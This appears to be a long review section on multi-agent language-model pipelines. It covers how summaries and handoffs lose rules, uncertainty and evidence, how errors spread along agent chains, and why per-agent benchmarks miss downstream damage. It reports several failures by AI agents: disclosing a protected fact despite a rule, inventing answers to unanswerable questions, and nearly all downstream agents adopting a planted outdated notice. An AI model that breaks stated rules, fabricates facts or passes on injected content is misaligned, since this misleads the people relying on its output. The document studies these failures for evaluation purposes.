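An agent can break a rule even when it has the whole source record. When a single agent received the full transcript and its markers, GPT-5-mini disclosed the protected fact in 20 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek in 11. With a prepared handoff that kept an explicit marker, GPT-5-mini disclosed it in two outputs and DeepSeek in one. A summary can therefore be a safer input than the original if it keeps the rule intact.

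### Doubt that stays with the summarising agent

The words "unaudited estimate" express someone else's doubt, and a checker can find them in the contract file. The summarising agent's own uncertainty is harder to detect. Suppose the file has a 90-day notice clause and an amendment that may or may not replace it. The agent could write "90 days" whether it is almost sure that the clause still applies or close to guessing.

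Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that handoffs routinely hide this difference. Theirs is a position paper, and its main argument is formal. Before an agent commits itself, they represent its state as a probability distribution π over possible outputs. The handoff applies a rule Φ that selects one output, y = Φ(π). Two very different distributions can lead to the same y:

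- π₁ gives three candidate search queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, an entropy of about 0.34 bits.
- π₂ gives them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, an entropy of about 1.58 bits.

If Φ selects the most likely query, the next agent receives the same text in both cases, so any risk estimate it makes from that text alone must also be the same. It may notice that the query looks poor, but it can't tell whether the first agent was confident. Shi and colleagues call this "confidence laundering", where an uncertain decision looks sound because it arrives as a clean answer, a valid tool call or a completed field.

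The logic holds whenever the outputs are identical, but an agent could vary its output, for example by writing "90 days, unless Amendment 3 has replaced clause 14". Shi and colleagues allow for this by adding a carrier of uncertainty, z, so that the handoff becomes (y, z). The carrier may be a score, a written explanation or data from the model's hidden states, which are the internal numbers it computes while generating text. The researchers favour hidden states, arguing that a score cannot show what is doubtful and that a written explanation depends on its phrasing and may be poorly calibrated.

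Their experiment compares these options with a small model, Qwen-1.5B, which answered questions from the HotpotQA dataset after a web search. They sampled 20 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated a spread over many groups as high uncertainty. A predictor then had to identify the uncertain cases from what the handoff contained. Its score, AUROC, is the chance that it ranks an uncertain case above a more certain one, so guessing scores 0.5.

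| Handoff | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 |
| Answer and hidden-state data | 0.874 |

This shows that uncertainty can be recovered better from some handoffs than from others, but not that a later agent would write a better document with the extra information. Shi and colleagues also report that an uncertainty signal made the receiving models less overconfident. That finding is more directly relevant to how the next agent behaves, but they did not test long summaries or drafting.

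Written statements of confidence would answer much of the objection, since in this test they closed about two-thirds of the gap between passing on the bare answer and passing on hidden states. They also work between models from different companies, and a manager can read them. Hidden states require access to the model's internals and a receiving agent that can use them.

A statement such as "confidence: medium" would probably help little, because it doesn't show the drafting agent which point to check. Naming the clause and the possible amendment does. Later summaries must also keep the statement, but hedges were among the markers that Wang and colleagues' models lost most often. A summarising agent can also report only the uncertainty it detects. If it misses the amendment, it may state 90 days with high confidence.

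### Missing evidence and too much trust

The drafting agent could judge a claim for itself if the summary included the supporting evidence. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) studied what happens when coding agents take over unfinished work with more or less of this evidence. They interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 software tasks and gave a successor the files as they stood, either alone or with the full log of earlier work, a free-form summary, or a structured note. The note had fixed fields, including test results and remaining uncertainty. The successors were three models with between 24 and 31 billion parameters.

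The notes were useful overall. They reduced the median number of steps by 20–46% compared with the files alone, depending on the model and type of note. They had a smaller effect on the share of tasks solved, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero for two of the three successors. Successors with the full log solved 1 to 6 percentage points more tasks than those with notes, though KC and Budathoki ran each combination only once in the main study.

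KC and Budathoki read through the runs and found two recurring problems with notes. Some notes told the general story but left out an exact test command or a warning that the successor needed. In other cases, the successor trusted the earlier agent's interpretation and continued down an unproductive path without rechecking the files, even though every prompt described the notes as historical evidence and told the successor to verify important claims. KC and Budathoki give no counts for either problem.

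In one task from the pytest project, the structured note left it unclear whether the earlier agent's changes had passed their tests, and the successor that received it failed. Successors given the free-form summary or the full log succeeded. In a task from the Sphinx project, only the successor with the structured note succeeded, because the note identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the earlier fix.

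The notes may occasionally have made the result worse. With unfinished work, the Gemma successor solved 17.3% of 110 cases from the files alone, 16.4% with a structured note and 15.5% with a free-form summary. The notes' results are lower by only one and two cases, so chance could easily explain the differences.

The drafting agent in the contract example can't check the files, so if the summary gives "60 days" without a clause number or quotation, the agent must either accept the figure or ask for help.

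### Summaries written from earlier summaries

Many systems update a summary by combining the last version with new material, so a fact can disappear before any agent has reason to think it matters. Suppose a supply contract has a 60-day notice period. In January, someone files a draft of Amendment 3, which would raise the period to 90 days once both sides sign. The summarising agent leaves the draft out because it has no force yet. In March, an email confirms that both sides have signed Amendment 3, but doesn't repeat its terms. An agent that has only the January summary and this email can't work out what changed, so the summary still gives 60 days.

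Liu (2026) examined this process in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one, two lamps show how to set two dials. Pressing a certain button starts a timed operation, and the attempt ends unless the player completes it correctly within three moves. Each attempt is scored out of five. A 300-character note from the game's designer is enough to explain all the rules, and models that received it scored at least 4.6 on average.

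Liu compared a chain of eight agents that played once each with a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything. After playing, each agent in the chain wrote a new 300-character note for the next one. All six models learned less in the chain, by 0.26 to 0.67 marks over the last four attempts. For most models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent on its fourth attempt.

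Two further versions of the chain separated the possible causes. In one, each new agent received the full record of earlier attempts instead of a note. In the other, each new agent still received a note of only 300 characters, but the agent writing it could read the full record first. The second version was the crucial test because it changed only what the writer could read. The length of the note, the request to the writer and the reader's position stayed the same.

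Let M be the single agent's score, F the score with full records, C the score with notes written from full records, and R the score of the ordinary chain. The total loss then splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The first part is the effect of changing agents, the second is the effect of compressing the record once, and the third is the effect of compressing it repeatedly. The table gives each effect in marks for the ten games in which each model lost the most.

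| Model | Changing agents | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss | Share from repeated compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 | 40% |

Liu concludes that most of the loss comes from summarising summaries. The results support this for two of the three models, but for GPT-5.6 Terra a single compression caused slightly more loss than repeated compression. For GPT-6 Astra, new agents with the full record did better than the single agent, which reduced the total loss and made repeated compression's share of it look larger, at 82%. Without that effect, repeated compression would account for 60% of the loss from both kinds of compression.

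Choosing the games with the largest losses may also exaggerate the benefit of the full record, since the ordinary chain may have done badly in some of them by chance. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model with which Liu ran the intervention on all 56 games. It recovered 0.39 marks (95% interval 0.15 to 0.64) of the 0.64 lost, or 61%. That effect is still substantial, and it supports writing each summary from the record.

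The contents of the notes help explain the result. GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary chains usually kept what an agent had already understood but rarely filled gaps. When one note stated a rule correctly, the next also did so 89% of the time. When a note left a rule out, the rule appeared in the next one only 14% of the time. When a note stated a rule wrongly, the next one repeated the mistake in 60% of cases and corrected it in 16%.

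Changing the request to the writer helped little. In GPT-6.1 Sol's ten worst games, the chain scored 1.65 with ordinary notes and 1.57 when Liu asked for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Asking the writer to revise the old note raised the score to 1.98. Access to the full record raised it to 3.47 without lengthening the note. Allowing ordinary notes of 1,500 characters raised it to 3.83, perhaps because they had room for observations that were still unexplained.

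The games resemble the January amendment more than the board-approval clause, because an agent often needs several attempts to work out their rules, whereas the clause states its condition in one sentence. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 marks in games that the single agent solved within two attempts, so Liu's explanation does not predict much damage to rules that are obvious from the start.

Wang and colleagues tested how well stated rules survived three handoffs in 12 of their scenarios. When each agent received the whole previous handoff, marker survival fell only modestly between the first handoff and the third, and the decline could have been due to chance. When each agent recalled only part of the previous handoff, survival fell by 0.381 for GPT-5-mini and 0.277 for DeepSeek. Disclosures did not rise steadily as survival fell, because later agents sometimes dropped the protected fact along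 with its rule.

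## What the drafting agent does with an error it receives

A drafting agent that receives a wrong figure may copy it, build on it, drop it or correct it. Two experiments from 2026 produced conflicting results about what usually happens. Singh and Pawar found that errors became harder to detect as four agents worked on a financial report, while Jamshidi and colleagues found that a hallucination score fell as two or three agents revised an answer. Much of the conflict probably arises because the teams gave their agents different material and measured different things.

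### One wrong number on its way to approval

In the contract example, the summary gives the notice period as 60 days instead of 90. Suppose the contract also sets a standing charge of $5,000 a day until it ends, and the summary reports this charge correctly. The company plans to give notice on 1 March, and the drafting agent writes the finance director a note to accompany the termination letter.

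| Step | Text in the note | Correct version | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | "The notice period is 60 days" | 90 days | The notice clause |
| Calculation | "The contract ends on 30 April, with $300,000 still to pay" | 30 May and $450,000 | The notice clause, the daily charge and the method of calculation |
| Explanation | "The short notice period keeps the cost of leaving low" | No basis for the claim | All of the above, and a view of what counts as "short" and "low" |
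| Approval | "Reviewed: dates and amounts agree" | They agree with each other but not with the contract | The contract file, which the reviewer doesn't have |

Anyone with the contract can look up a copied number. The $300,000 is harder to check because it doesn't appear in the file, and the correct $450,000 wouldn't either. The checker has to divide $300,000 by $5,000 and compare the result, 60, with the notice clause. By the third step, the text may contain no number at all. The only check available to the reviewer is to multiply 60 by $5,000, which confirms the total and misses the error. The reviewer's approval then gives the finance director a reason to look less closely.

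Calculation sometimes exposes an error instead, so errors are most likely to go uncorrected when they produce believable results. If the summary had given 900 days, the note would show a charge of $4.5 million, which someone would probably question.

### Altered figures in a chain of four agents

Singh and Pawar tested this process in a chain of four agents, all running gpt-4o-mini. The researcher extracts figures from company filings, and the analyst calculates yearly changes and ratios from the researcher's text alone. The writer then turns the results into a narrative of 300 to 500 words. The reviewer receives no source documents, so it checks only whether the narrative is consistent with itself. Singh and Pawar used 140 of the 150 questions in FinanceBench, leaving out ten whose answers had no figures to alter.

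After the researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in total. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. Two tools then searched each agent's output for the errors. A gpt-4o judge, which had no source documents, flagged claims that looked suspicious. The other tool was a retrieval checker that used no language model and compared numbers with the dataset's answers and evidence and with the researcher's original text, allowing a 1% difference.

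| Output checked | gpt-4o judge | Retrieval checker | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Neither instrument detected 82 of the altered figures (23.7%) in the final text. Of these, 37 were detectable only in the researcher's output, and another 31 remained detectable until the writer's turn. Detection fell most between the researcher and the analyst, when raw figures became calculations. The reviewer had little effect on detection, which suggests that calculation and rewriting hid the errors more than editorial approval did.

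Singh and Pawar claim that every error was detectable at the first stage, so the chain alone made errors undetectable. But their detection rate at that stage was 97.7%, which means both instruments missed eight figures. The paper's detailed counts show only that no figure went undetected at all four stages. The eight missed figures hardly affect the overall trend.

The reason for the trend is less certain. An instrument can miss an error because later text disguises it or because an agent has left it out. In another experiment, which tested checks between agents, an unchecked chain running Gemini 2.5 Flash still contained 92.2% of the altered figures after the analyst, 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% at the end. If the gpt-4o-mini chain behaved similarly, some of the 82 undetected errors may no longer have been in the report. They could still have made other figures wrong, since a growth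 rate calculated from a false cost remains false after the cost is removed.

Singh and Pawar also don't report the judge's false-alarm rate, meaning how often gpt-4o flagged correct figures. A judge that flagged every figure would detect 100% of errors without distinguishing them from correct figures. Without the false-alarm rate, we can't tell how much of the fall in detection from 72.0% to 50.9% came from disguised errors and how much came from the judge flagging less when reading prose.

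The altered figures are also simpler than the errors summarising agents make, because each began as a single wrong number in otherwise correct text, with no missing conditions or vague wording. Singh and Pawar did not test alterations below 5%, and they expect their numerical checks to find fewer of those. The false Boeing figure in their illustration is 12.8% too high, and the experiment changed every dollar amount by more than that. The agents and the judge were models from 2024, and newer ones might notice more inconsistencies.

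### Whether a better model would notice

In a second experiment, Singh and Pawar asked more models to find the same 346 errors in the researcher's output, where the figures were still in their original form. None of the models had access to the filings.

| Model | Errors detected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 51.4% | 46.2–56.6% |
| gpt-4o (from the first experiment) | 72.0% | 67.1–76.6% |
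| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% | 67.6–77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.7% | 71.1–80.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% | 83.2–90.5% |

Altered percentages were easier to detect than altered dollar amounts. Qwen detected 98.0% of the altered percentages and 85.6% of the altered dollar amounts, while Llama detected 71.4% and 49.3%. A shift of a few percentage points can double a growth rate, but a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher.

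Singh and Pawar conclude that detection without sources has a "structural ceiling" that better models cannot remove. The argument is sound for an isolated, plausible figure, since nothing in the text shows whether it is correct. But financial figures rarely appear alone. Revenue, costs and profit have to add up, and a model may have memorized a well-known company's accounts during training.

The experiment therefore doesn't establish what the ceiling is, and the best model did much better than the others. Singh and Pawar also estimate that Qwen would detect only 60–65% of errors in the final report, but they didn't run Qwen on the later stages. They applied the losses measured in their own pipeline to Qwen's first-stage result.

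### Filling a gap in the summary

If the summary leaves out board approval, the drafting agent has no error to copy, but it can write the letter without mentioning approval, mark the point as unknown, or invent a statement that the signatory has full authority. It would be more likely to invent the statement if the template had a space for one or if it were told to leave nothing incomplete.

The closest evidence comes from deep research agents, which plan web searches, read the results and write a report. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six of these systems on 25 questions that had answers and 25 that did not. They made the unanswerable questions by changing details, such as dates, in answerable ones until nothing satisfied every condition. The correct response to these was to report that no answer existed.

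| System | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 0% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% |

These figures are slightly inflated because Zhan and colleagues ran each question twice and accepted a correct response from either run. The systems from Qwen and Salesforce declined most of the unanswerable questions but answered none of the answerable ones correctly. They may have been declining hard questions in general, without recognising which ones lacked an answer.

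Zhan and colleagues looked for the first error in each failed run and found that some runs had no hallucination before the final answer. In these runs, the Salesforce system tended to decline to answer, while the commercial systems often invented an answer.

A drafting agent may be more likely to miss a gap than these systems were, because a request for a termination letter contains no question about board approval. Gap-filling varied greatly between the systems, but the results don't include a rate for letters written from incomplete summaries.

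### Errors near the start of a long task

Zhan and colleagues also examined how errors build on one another within a single research task. They divided each run into three equal stages and linked two errors if the earlier claim implied the later error or a later action relied on the earlier claim. In the systems from Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others arose in the first third. The Salesforce system had fewer such errors early on, and more than 40% of its errors arose in the last third.

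Errors that lead to other errors are likely to be somewhat concentrated at the start of any long task, because an early error has more later steps to affect. Zhan and colleagues also inferred the links between early and later errors from the text. They did not correct the early errors and run the tasks again to see whether the later errors disappeared.

By Zhan and colleagues' main measure, hallucinations rarely propagated. In the five systems whose plans were visible, between 0.2% and 1.8% of planned actions relied on an earlier hallucination. The measure covers actions such as a new search, but not false claims that an agent only copied into its report. The low rates are still notable because the test questions were unusually difficult. The researchers chose 75 of the 100 questions because two other research agents had hallucinated heavily on them, and the other 25 were the unanswerable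 questions.

The agents also used early search results more than later ones, even when the later results were more relevant. This could make an early mistake harder to correct, because better evidence arrives after the agent has settled on an account. In a chain where one agent summarises and another drafts, the drafting agent receives any error in the summary at the start and has no later search results to correct it.

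### Chains in which the hallucination score fell

Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 chains on ten general topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Half the chains had two agents and half had three. Each agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The hallucination score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Factual accuracy measures how well the answer's claims agree with a set of verified facts.

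| Chain | Hallucination score, first agent | Hallucination score, last agent | Factual accuracy, first agent | Factual accuracy, last agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

The researchers matched each claim with the most similar claim in the next agent's answer and classed 35.2% of these transitions as corrections. Hallucinations weakened in 19.4%, persisted in 21.3% and worsened in 7.3%. Later agents deleted claims in 11.4% and "overcorrected" in 3.8%, meaning they distorted a true claim, removed it unnecessarily or left it unsupported. The deletions and overcorrections help explain how the hallucination score and factual accuracy could both fall, since an agent can make fewer errors by saying less.

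The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 between the first and last agents is also partly a difference between two models, because GPT-5.3 seems always to have come first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The average score reported for GPT-5.3 matches the first-place average to six decimal places, and the score for LLaMA-3-70B matches the third-place average just as closely.

Jamshidi and colleagues also tested all six orders of the models, which helps separate the two effects. GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 when it came last, compared with an average of 0.418 when it came first in the main experiment. Reading earlier answers therefore seems to have lowered its score by about 0.09, a little over half of the reported fall of 0.15. In another comparison, a single model scored 0.371 when it revised its own answer and 0.417 when it didn't. Revision lowered the score, but by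 less than the main result suggests.

### What the hallucination score measures

The score has two parts. The first compares each claim, c, with a list of reference facts. It uses cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and is close to 1 when their meanings are close. Let s(c) be the claim's similarity to the nearest reference fact, and let ψ(c) be its resemblance to known patterns of hallucination. The score for the claim is:

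r(c) = [(1 − s(c)) + λψ(c)] / (1 + λ)

The number λ sets the weight of the patterns. The average of r(c) over all the claims gives H_rule. For the second part, H_LLM, a language model judges whether each claim is correct, unsupported, fabricated or inconsistent. The final score combines them:

H = w H_rule + (1 − w) H_LLM

The contract example shows why similarity is a poor test of truth. If the only reference fact is "The contract has a 90-day notice period", the false claim "The contract has a 60-day notice period" might have a similarity of 0.95 because it uses almost the same words. The true claim "The board must approve termination" might have a similarity of 0.40 because it concerns something else. If ψ is 0.4 for both claims and λ is 1, the true claim gets a higher hallucination score (0.5) than the false one (0.225).

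The language-model judge could correct this, but the weight w reduces the judge's share of the final score as the answer more closely resembles the reference facts. The weight is w = 1 / (1 + e^(−γκ)), where κ is the average similarity of the answer's claims, minus a penalty if the similarities vary. With γ at 5 and every claim at a similarity of 0.95, the judge would supply less than 1% of the score. Jamshidi and colleagues tuned λ and γ on separate data, so the effect in their experiment may have been smaller than in this invented case.

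A score of 0.272 also doesn't mean that 27% of the claims were false, because even a true claim can score above zero. The formula for ψ(c) passes the similarity through a function that never reaches zero. If the representations have length 1, ψ(c) is at least 0.27, and a true claim that repeats a reference fact word for word would still score about 0.13 with λ at 1.

The result also depends heavily on the scoring method. When the researchers stopped splitting answers into separate claims, the three-agent score rose from 0.272 to 0.338. Splitting is part of the measurement and should not affect the agents' behaviour, but removing it raised the score by 0.066, almost as much as the average fall of 0.072 from one agent to the next.

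A later agent could lower an answer's score by rewriting it in more standard terms, without making it more accurate. The fall in factual accuracy is consistent with this, although the fall was small and accuracy also depends on the list of reference facts. The experiment is reasonable evidence that later agents changed or removed doubtful claims, but weak evidence that the final answers were more truthful.

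### Why some chains might repair errors

Only Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original prompt and all the earlier answers, but access to the prompt may not explain why their results differed. The prompt asked for information without supplying documents, so it offered little evidence against a false claim. A later agent could correct a statement about photosynthesis mainly because its training had covered the subject. Training is much less likely to help with an altered figure from a company filing.

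Results from Xie and colleagues suggest that seeing earlier outputs is not enough for agents to reject an error. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the instructions of the first agent in a chain. Later agents could read the work of several earlier ones, and the last agent had a reviewing role. In a chain of four agents built with MetaGPT, every agent adopted the notice in every run. In a similar chain built with LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents adopted it. The earlier outputs repeated the notice but gave no reason to reject it. Putting the notice in the first agent's instructions probably also increased adoption, because models learn to follow instructions, so agents may adopt an ordinary error in a summary less often.

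The most direct evidence about access to sources comes from debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared different designs on the same questions. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets whose questions require facts from several documents, giving the agents a retrieval tool reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

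Retrieval may have prevented first-round errors as well as helped agents correct them. To look at correction more closely, Pitre and colleagues compared failed debates with 500 successful ones. They found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates. Mistakes in reasoning appeared in 35% of both groups, which suggests that making a mistake did not by itself decide the outcome. Failures of recovery or correction appeared in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones, but this gap is weaker evidence because a debate that ends with the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover.

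The best explanation for the disagreement is that later agents correct an error when their training or separate evidence gives them reason to doubt it. None of these experiments tested this by changing only the available evidence in a chain that summarises and then drafts. If the explanation is correct, a drafting agent might notice a wrong date for a public holiday, which it could know from training, but would repeat a wrong notice period if it had no other source for it.

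### A model of adoption and recovery

Xie and colleagues describe spread and repair in a single equation, based on models of epidemics. It follows one false claim through a group of agents over several rounds. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. In the next round:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. The adoption probability, β, is the chance that reading the claim in one agent's output leads another to adopt it. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent drops the claim through self-correction, outside checks or forgetting. The first term covers agents that keep a claim they have already adopted, and the second covers new adoption.

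If β is 0.5, an agent that has not yet adopted the claim has a 0.5 chance of adopting it after reading the output of one agent that certainly has. After reading the output of two such agents, the chance is 1 − 0.5², or 0.75. The model treats the two exposures as independent, although two agents that repeat the same summary provide no independent evidence.

When few agents hold the claim, the equation simplifies to a matrix calculation. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, the numbers that determine how repeated multiplication by the matrix makes quantities grow or shrink. In each round, the claim's spread grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A). The model therefore predicts growth when:

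βρ(A) > δ

To calibrate the model, Xie and colleagues ran five agents for five rounds in several arrangements, with 20 trials of each. The table shows three of these arrangements and the spectral radius calculated from each.

| Arrangement | ρ(A) | β | δ | βρ(A) | Average share of agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent reads every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98.2% |
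| A central agent exchanges messages with the other four | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |

The growth condition gives the wrong prediction for the chain. Xie and colleagues call this arrangement "layered", but they define it as five agents in a line, each reading only the one before. This graph has no loops, so its spectral radius is zero. For the error to grow, 0 would have to exceed 0.005. The condition therefore implies that the error should fade, but it reached 92% of the agents.

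The condition tests whether a claim can return to agents that have already passed it on and so reinforce itself. A claim can't return in a one-way chain, but it can still pass from agent to agent into the final document. With one summarising agent, one drafting agent and a single handoff, the chance that the draft adopts an error is β, whatever the spectral radius. If each agent in a chain of five acts once and the adoption probability is 0.92 at every handoff, an error has a 0.92⁴, or about 72%, chance of reaching the end.

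In this calibration, the "claim" was a random codeword with no meaning, and Xie and colleagues counted an agent as affected if its output contained the exact string, so the value of 0.92 does not estimate how often agents believe false claims. They also started the fitted model with every agent at the same level of adoption, which makes the fit a weak test of how an error moves along a chain.

An agent also can't turn a codeword into a total, an end date or a reason, as happened with the 60-day notice period. Xie and colleagues use a wider definition of adoption elsewhere that covers such changes, but the calibration did not measure them. If an agent wrote "$300,000 still to pay" without mentioning 60 days, the codeword test would have counted it as unaffected.

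## Why each agent's benchmark score can stay the same

Suppose the company with the supply contracts tests its summarising agent and its drafting agent every month, and both scores stay the same while a growing share of its termination letters contain mistakes. The scores can still be accurate, because the letters can get worse in ways that the test inputs and marking schemes don't cover.

### Clean inputs for the drafting agent

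The drafting agent's benchmark score estimates how often it writes a good letter from a sound summary. Call that share a. Let b be the share of good letters it writes from defective summaries, and q the share of live summaries that are sound:

Live quality = qa + (1 − q)b

If a is 0.95 and b is 0.10, live quality falls from about 92% to 78% when q falls from 0.96 to 0.80. The benchmark measures only a, so its score stays at 95%.

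The benchmark can also miss a change in the drafting agent. A new version that fills gaps more confidently has a lower b, but may score the same on sound summaries. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) recommends measuring every intermediate output in a chain, because faults in early steps affect later ones.

### Equal marks for unequal claims

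A common way to score a summary is to split it into claims and calculate the share that the source record supports. Every claim gets the same weight, although the draft may rely on only a few.

In an invented example, two versions of a summarising agent each write 100 summaries containing 20 claims each. Each version makes 40 unsupported claims, no more than one per summary. The drafting agent repeats any error in a claim it relies on, and the other errors do not affect its draft.

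| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 1,960 of 2,000 (98%) | 1,960 of 2,000 (98%) |
| Summaries with no unsupported claim | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Errors in claims the draft relies on | 4 | 20 |
| Drafts made defective by the summary | 4 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Drafting agent's score on clean summaries | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Replacing version A with version B produces five times as many defective drafts, but neither agent's score changes. Counting error-free summaries doesn't reveal the difference either, because both versions produce the same number of them. If the drafting agent adopted only half of the relevant errors, about 2 drafts would be defective with version A and about 10 with version B.

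Suppose each draft relies on 4 of the 20 claims. Version A then gets about 1% of those claims wrong, and version B about 5%. On the other 16 claims, which are background details, the error rate is 2.25% for version A and 1.25% for version B. Both versions therefore have the same error rate across all 20 claims, about 2%, even though version B makes more errors on the details the letter needs.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tested existing scores of this type and found them insensitive to errors in key information. The paper's own measures, which weight information by importance, did moderately better, though it notes that the weights have no obvious source. For a drafting chain, the weights should come from the task, because the notice period matters more in a termination letter than in a report on the supplier's products.

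Some scores can miss an error even in an important claim. ROUGE, an older measure of summaries, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text. Rudd and colleagues point out that a summary placing the Apollo 11 landing on Mars could get a high ROUGE score because most of its other words match. Similarly, a summary that says "60 days' notice" when the reference says "90 days' notice" would still get credit for the matching words.

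### Missing facts and faithfulness scores

A faithfulness score divides the number of supported claims by the number of claims in the summary. An omitted fact appears in neither number.

Leaving facts out can even raise the score. Suppose the operator tells version B to drop any claim it can't support, and it drops the 20 wrong claims that drafts rely on. It now makes 1,980 claims, 1,960 of them supported, so its score rises from 98% to 99%. The same 20 drafts now have a gap where they had an error. Some may be safer if the drafting agent asks for the missing fact, but the score rises whether or not it asks.

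To score omissions, *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds a list of what a text should contain by asking a language model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request (r) and for how central it is to the topic (s). It rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

The highest-ranked facts form a "should-include" set, and the score is the share of that set that the text covers. The weights α and β affect which facts are in the set. Suppose the board-approval clause is rated 5 for relevance and 3 for centrality, while the description of the goods is rated 2 and 5. With both weights at 0.5, board approval ranks higher, at 0.75 to 0.625. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.8, the description of the goods ranks higher, at 0.85 to 0.6. A summary that describes the goods but omits the board-approval condition could then score well on coverage.

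### Rare cases in an average

Suppose a 500-item benchmark has ten items about board approval. The old summarising agent gets nine of them right and its replacement gets one. The overall score falls by 1.6 percentage points, or not at all if the replacement gets eight more of the other items right. Yet one letter sent without authority could cost the company more than many letters with minor faults.

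Any average can hide failures on a rare type of case, as a small experiment in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers trained a model of 14.2 million parameters to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. They made training examples by joining two shorter strings and using the longer of the two runs the model had found in them as the answer. That answer is wrong whenever the longest run crosses the join. The trained model had high overall accuracy, but its accuracy approached zero on runs that crossed the join and were at least three symbols longer than any run in either half. The model was tiny and the task was artificial.

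### Live material that differs from the test set

A benchmark score also depends on the mix of cases in the test set. Suppose the summarising agent handles 96% of contracts without amendments correctly and 70% of those with them. If 10% of the test contracts have amendments, the agent scores 93.4%. If 40% of live contracts come to have amendments, its live accuracy is 85.6%, while its benchmark score is still 93.4%.

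Rudd and colleagues advise developers to keep test sets representative of actual use and to update them as that use changes. They treat user dissatisfaction despite high scores as a sign that the test set is unrepresentative. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends including realistic samples from live use because developers tend to choose convenient examples.

Running the same automatic marker on live summaries may not solve the problem, because the marker's accuracy may also differ there. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) compared systems' outputs with deliberately worsened versions and found that a metric's accuracy varied between settings, by an amount that depended on the task. For example, a marker that performed well on short contracts might miss more errors in long ones.

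### Changes smaller than the sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of possible cases, so its score varies by chance. Rudd and colleagues give the standard formula for the number of items a test needs:

n = z² m(1 − m) / ε²

The margin of error is ε = z√(m(1 − m)/n), where m is the expected score, n is the number of test items, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a score of 90% on 500 items, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 2.6 percentage points either way. Reducing it to one point would take about 3,460 items.

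The comparison between two versions is even less certain if each is tested on a different set of 500 items. The margin of error for the difference between two scores near 90% is about 3.7 points, so a real fall of two points could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

Testing both versions on the same items usually makes the comparison more precise, because only the items where their results differ then matter. Suppose the new version fails ten items that the old one passed and passes none that the old one failed. Its score is two points lower, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.2% of the time. If the new version instead fails 30 items that the old one passed and passes 20 that the old one failed, its score drops by the same amount, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time. An operator who keeps only the two overall scores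 can't tell these cases apart.

A larger benchmark reduces only the error from chance. Testing versions A and B on a million summaries would confirm that both score 98% but would not show which causes more defective drafts.

### Self-defeating improvements

The general problem predates language-model agents. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which one machine-learning model supplies input to another. They call a change a "self-defeating improvement" if it improves a model's results on its own test but makes at least one later model worse, even after developers retrain the later models for the new input.

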